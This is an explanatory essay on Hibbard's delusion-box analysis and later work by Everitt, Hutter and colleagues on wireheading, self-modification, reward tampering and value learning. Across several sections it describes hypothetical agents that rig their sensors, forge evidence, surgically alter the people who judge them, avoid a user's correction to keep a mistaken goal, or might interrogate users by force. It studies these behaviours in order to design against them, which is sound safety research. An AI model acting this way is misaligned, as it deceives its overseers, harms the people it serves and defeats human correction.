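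A weaker claim than Hibbard's holds quite generally. Everitt and Hutter point out that altering a signal can never make it more informative. Good's theorem then implies that no use of the box can beat honest observation, provided that the utility function ignores the state of the sensors, looking does not itself lower utility, and the agent will go on using the same utility function. Whether honest observation is strictly better than the box depends on what decisions the agent still has to make. An agent that looks after Smith for years will have many, since he might fall ill at any time and the agent can't treat him unless it notices. For an agent like this Hibbard's conclusion is probably right, although sharper probabilities are not the reason. But the agent has a motive to protect only the observations that it might act on. If Smith's illness becomes incurable and the agent can do nothing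 more for him, its utility function gives it no reason to keep watching.

### Worlds without chance

Hibbard notes one exception. If the environment is deterministic, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations to predict it, so it places no extra value on them. The seven-step world without the flips shows this. An agent that knows its place in the cycle will always know it, so it can leave the box on permanently and still guess r correctly every time. The agent also gains nothing from the box, so it is indifferent to using it. Hibbard replies in his book that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever learn to predict it perfectly.

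An agent can learn something by looking even in a deterministic world, because it may know all the rules and still not know what state the world is in. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (2012) deals with problems in which the agent's only uncertainty is about the starting state. If it knew that state, it would know all the later ones as well.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proves that for any partially observed random environment and any finite number of steps, there is a deterministic environment that the agent can't distinguish from it by any actions or observations. In the deterministic environment, all the uncertainty is in the starting state. For the seven-step world, the starting state could include a fixed list of every step at which a flip will occur. The agent doesn't know what is on the list, so it still loses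 0.01 by spending a single step in the box.

Hibbard therefore needs the agent to remain uncertain about something that could change its decisions, and any agent in the physical world will be uncertain about a great deal. Randomness in the universe is neither necessary nor sufficient. The coin-toss world is random, but at three steps out of four the agent there has nothing to learn by looking.

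## Whether the agent would tamper with its goals, its evidence or its overseers

In Hibbard's two toy worlds, the agent can cheat only by overwriting its own observations. A machine in the physical world could also rewrite the utility function in its own program, or manipulate the people whose opinions determine its utility.

### Rewriting its own goal

An agent whose utility function keeps it out of the delusion box might replace that function with one that lets it in. To study this, Hibbard has the agent choose two things at every step: an action, and the policy it will follow from then on. (A policy is a rule that gives, for each history, the next action and the next policy.) The value of a policy π is

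v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

Here a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π chooses after h, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each further step. As before, the value of a history that ends in an action is an average over the possible observations. Hibbard's agent, π*, picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. If keeping its own policy ties for the highest value, the agent keeps that policy.

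The u in this formula is always the agent's present utility function. Suppose John Smith will be healthy 90% of the time if the agent looks after him and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If the agent switched to a utility function that always equals 1, it would have no reason to look after him. Measured by its present function, the switch would lower its average utility from 0.9 to 0.5. The score of 1 it would give itself afterwards doesn't enter the calculation.

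Proposition 4 states that π* never changes its policy, so it never changes its utility function either. The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would be worth more than π* after at least one possible observation. Both policies get the same utility for the history up to that point, so the other policy would have to choose a better pair of action and next policy, which is impossible because π* always chooses the best pair.

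The proposition assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. When Hibbard restates the proposition in his book, he adds that the agent must have enough resources to calculate all these values. No real agent has those resources.

The proof doesn't involve an environment model, and Hibbard points out that the result is not specific to model-based utility functions. A reward-seeking agent would also keep its goal, and would go on using the delusion box to achieve it. Proposition 4 therefore applies to bad utility functions as well as good ones. It supports Hibbard's case by showing that an agent that already has a reason to avoid the box will keep it.

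Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much depends on the way the agent looks ahead. They assume that it can make any change to itself at any time, and they compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or changed | Seeks to change its goal |
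| Ignorant | Its present one | Present | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a program. It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 for every situation by typing a certain command. The hedonistic agent types the command because that gives it the highest possible utility at every future step. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that utility. The ignorant agent expects to play equally well whether or not it types the command, so it might type it for no reason. A Mars rover that planned like the ignorant agent could drive into a rock and wreck its own computer, because it would expect to drive just as well afterwards. The realistic agent foresees that typing the command would make it stop trying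 to win at chess, so it doesn't type it.

Hibbard's agent counts as realistic because Everitt and colleagues describe his way of valuing policies as equivalent to theirs. But they think his result is too weak for safety purposes, because it shows only that an optimal agent can leave itself unmodified. They prove that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, however it breaks ties. Such an agent might install faster code, for example, but any policy it adopts will still act optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches.

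They also observe that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates every change to itself as no better or worse than staying the same, so a rule against changing without a strict gain would stop it from changing, even though it foresees nothing.

Their own theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent whose utility is its reported score would keep that utility function but might still tamper with the program that reports the score.

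### Falsifying the evidence

Hibbard's answer to agents that tamper with their information requires the designer to describe in advance what matters. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter call this the main drawback of agents designed this way, especially if the goal is as vague as making people happy. Rewards are much easier to provide, because the designer only has to judge results as they come. Everitt and Hutter try to keep this convenience without giving the agent a reason to forge its rewards.

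In their model, a judge with the true utility function u* looks at the state of the world, s, and issues a true reward, u*(s). This reward then passes through a delusion function d, so that the agent receives

r = d(u*(s))

The function d leaves the reward unchanged unless the agent has tampered with its sensors, in which case d might return 1 whatever reward the judge gives.

The agent doesn't know the true utility function u*. It starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and it treats the reward as evidence about which one is true. When it receives reward r in state s, it discards every candidate that gives s a value other than r, then scores the state by the candidates that remain. Everitt and Hutter call this value reinforcement learning.

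This change alone achieves nothing. All the remaining candidates give s the value r, so the agent's estimate of its utility always equals the reward it received, and it wants high rewards just as much as an ordinary reward-seeker does. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can bring about either a neutral position or a loss. It has two candidate utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
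|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent plays for the neutral position, it gets 0. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show a reward of 1, only u₂ fits the evidence, and under u₂ the loss is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers to lose and to manipulate the evidence in favour of the goal that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing an action only if two predictions of the agent's reward agree in every state the action might lead to. One prediction comes from the agent's model of the world, which includes the effects of rigged sensors, and the other comes from its beliefs about the true utility function. After a loss with a rigged sensor, the model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but the agent's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. An honest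 loss is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent plays for the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that the reward drops out of the agent's calculation for all allowed actions, so the agent scores each state by averaging over the candidates, weighted by their present probabilities. It can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action because of what it will learn to want from that reward. They compare this to looking in a fridge for milk, where a person learns from seeing the milk but not from deciding to look. An agent that deludes itself is like someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

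The designer of this agent must supply a set of candidates, with starting probabilities that agree with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensors are accurate. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or find the sensors in the agent's model. The agent can get most of the information about its goal later, through rewards, whereas Hibbard's designer has to put all of it in the specification.

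Everitt and Hutter tested this in a small simulation with 20 states, 10 candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. The reward-seeker always chose a state in which its sensor was rigged to show 3. The restricted agent worked out its starting probabilities from two states whose sensors were known to be accurate, and under most settings it was then allowed to choose only states with accurate sensors.

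The theory is at an early stage and covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. An agent that acted repeatedly might want to remove the restriction from its program, because it rules out actions the agent would otherwise score more highly. Hibbard had already warned in his book that agents maximising utility under constraints will act to remove the constraints. Another problem arises if one of the candidate utility functions equates utility with whatever reward the sensor displays, since no reward, genuine or forged, can then count as evidence against that candidate. Everitt and Hutter hope that such candidates will start with probabilities too low to matter.

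Three years later, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates rewards, from tampering with the information that program receives. They offer Hibbard's idea as a solution only to the second problem, of which the delusion box is an example. They call it "belief-based rewards" because the reward function calculates rewards from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of its raw observations.

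In their example, an agent on a grid gets rewards for pushing diamonds into a goal area, and it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If the reward depends on the camera image, the pictures bring as much reward as real diamonds. But the pictures can come off, so a model predicts the camera image better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function based on this model can reward only real diamonds. Hibbard's agent learns about the hidden variable in the seven-step world in much the same way.

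Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function accurately determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. This is Hibbard's matching problem, made worse because the agent can gain from a bad match. If the reward function wrongly counts certain beliefs as success, the agent may act to acquire those beliefs.

The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal how the task is going. If nothing the agent could observe depended on John Smith's health, a model trained to predict observations would not need to represent his health.

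Replacing the agent's model can also change what its reward function encourages. One model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may resist further learning to keep its present model. Everitt and colleagues note that updating the reward function along with the model would avoid the problem. Hibbard's agent does this by matching its specification to each new model, so it has a reason to resist only if it expects the new match to be worse as judged by its present utility function.

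Belief-based rewards don't stop an agent from rewriting its reward function or corrupting the human feedback that trains it. To prevent the rewriting, Everitt and colleagues recommend that the agent judge the future by its current reward function, as Hibbard's agent does in Proposition 4, and they show that this method can be combined with belief-based rewards. They assume that the reward function and the model affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Even when all the assumptions hold, the reward function may poorly describe what the designer wanted.

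### Altering the people who judge

In his 2012 conference paper, Hibbard proposes deriving a good utility function from the agent's model of each living person. For every possible future, the agent asks each simulated person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, and its utility depends on the average of these ratings. He concedes that such an agent would be motivated to change people so that they are easier to please.

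In the book, Hibbard finds the same fault in his 2001 proposal to reward machines for happy faces, voices and body language. A drawing in the book shows an agent performing brain surgery on the man it works for, so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him.

Computing utility from a model doesn't prevent this, because the agent isn't deluded. Its model correctly represents people who, after the surgery, are delighted with everything.

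Hibbard's remedy has people judge the future by the values they hold now. The agent runs one copy of its model forward to the possible future and leaves another copy at the present. A simulated person from the present copy then explores the future by sight and sound and rates it. If surgery would lead people to rate a neglected world at 1, but their present selves would rate it at 0.1, the agent uses 0.1.

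The book expresses this as a three-argument utility function, u(h_m, h_x, h′). The agent learns its model from the history h_m. The judges are the people who exist at the end of the history h_x, and they judge the future h′. When the agent chooses an action, it uses the history up to the present for both h_m and h_x, so nothing it does later can change the judges. The two-argument function has no separate argument that specifies the judges.

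Hibbard also closes two related loopholes. The agent counts only people alive at present, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Anyone who dies stays in the average with a rating of 0, because otherwise the agent could raise the average by letting dissatisfied people die. He admits that the ratings have a weakness, since the simulated people giving them only visualise a future and don't live through it.

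### Keeping the goal up to date

The values people hold now will go out of date. Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he thinks people in the future would find it catastrophic to be governed by ours. The agent must therefore consult people again from time to time and redefine its utility function.

Proposition 4 doesn't rule out these updates, because it covers only the changes an agent chooses to make, and the updates are part of the agent's definition. But by the same reasoning, the agent has a motive to remove them. If it expects people to want something different in twenty years, the update will make things worse according to their present values. Hibbard says Stuart Armstrong calls one case of this problem "motivated value selection". Hibbard thinks the problem is more general, so he prefers to call it an inconsistency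 between the agent's utility function and its definition.

In their study of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a certain square, a user corrects the mistake. A realistic agent judges the correction by its current reward function, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent fails because it protects its goal, as expected from Proposition 4.

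In value reinforcement learning, the agent avoids this conflict by scoring an outcome with the beliefs it will hold after receiving the reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent that used only its present beliefs would try not to learn.

Hibbard's own solution is a "self-modelling" agent, which scores each of its past actions by how good the history since then has been, according to the values people held just before the action. It learns to predict these scores from its actions and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. Because the utility function used for scoring is redefined at every step, the agent learns the procedure for updating its goal rather than one fixed version of it. Hibbard argues that this makes the agent less likely to interfere with the updates.

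This brings back the incentive to alter people, because an agent that makes people easier to please now will get higher scores for its later actions. Hibbard therefore adds a filter in which the agent also rates the same stretch of history by the values people held after the action. If these ratings are higher, the action gets a score of 0. The strictest version applies this penalty if there is an increase at any later time, while a looser version considers only the average increase.

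The filter can't distinguish manipulation from other reasons people's values change. Hibbard expects people's values to change as this kind of AI educates them and reduces poverty. If education led people to appreciate the same events more, the strictest version of the filter would score every action taken before the change 0, including actions that had nothing to do with it. The filter also ignores changes that make people harder to please.

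Hibbard doesn't claim to have proved that the self-modelling agent will keep following its design. Proposition 4 doesn't apply to it, partly because it can only approximate the best action. He would exclude actions that directly rewrite the agent's program, but concedes that no simple filter could exclude indirect methods, such as building another machine to do the rewriting. The agent must therefore have no motive to change its program, and he suggests estimating the probability of failure and reducing it as far as possible.

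Everitt and colleagues describe a simpler agent that accepts correction. It plans as though its current reward function will govern all its future actions, even though the user may change it. In the example with the rocks, this agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

Another design by Everitt and colleagues uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Like Hibbard's use of present values, this prevents the agent from gaining by manipulating the user. It can also take account of changes in the user's values that would have happened anyway, which a design based on present values can't. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy. The agent also benefits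 from learning more about what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this motive might lead it to interrogate the user by force.
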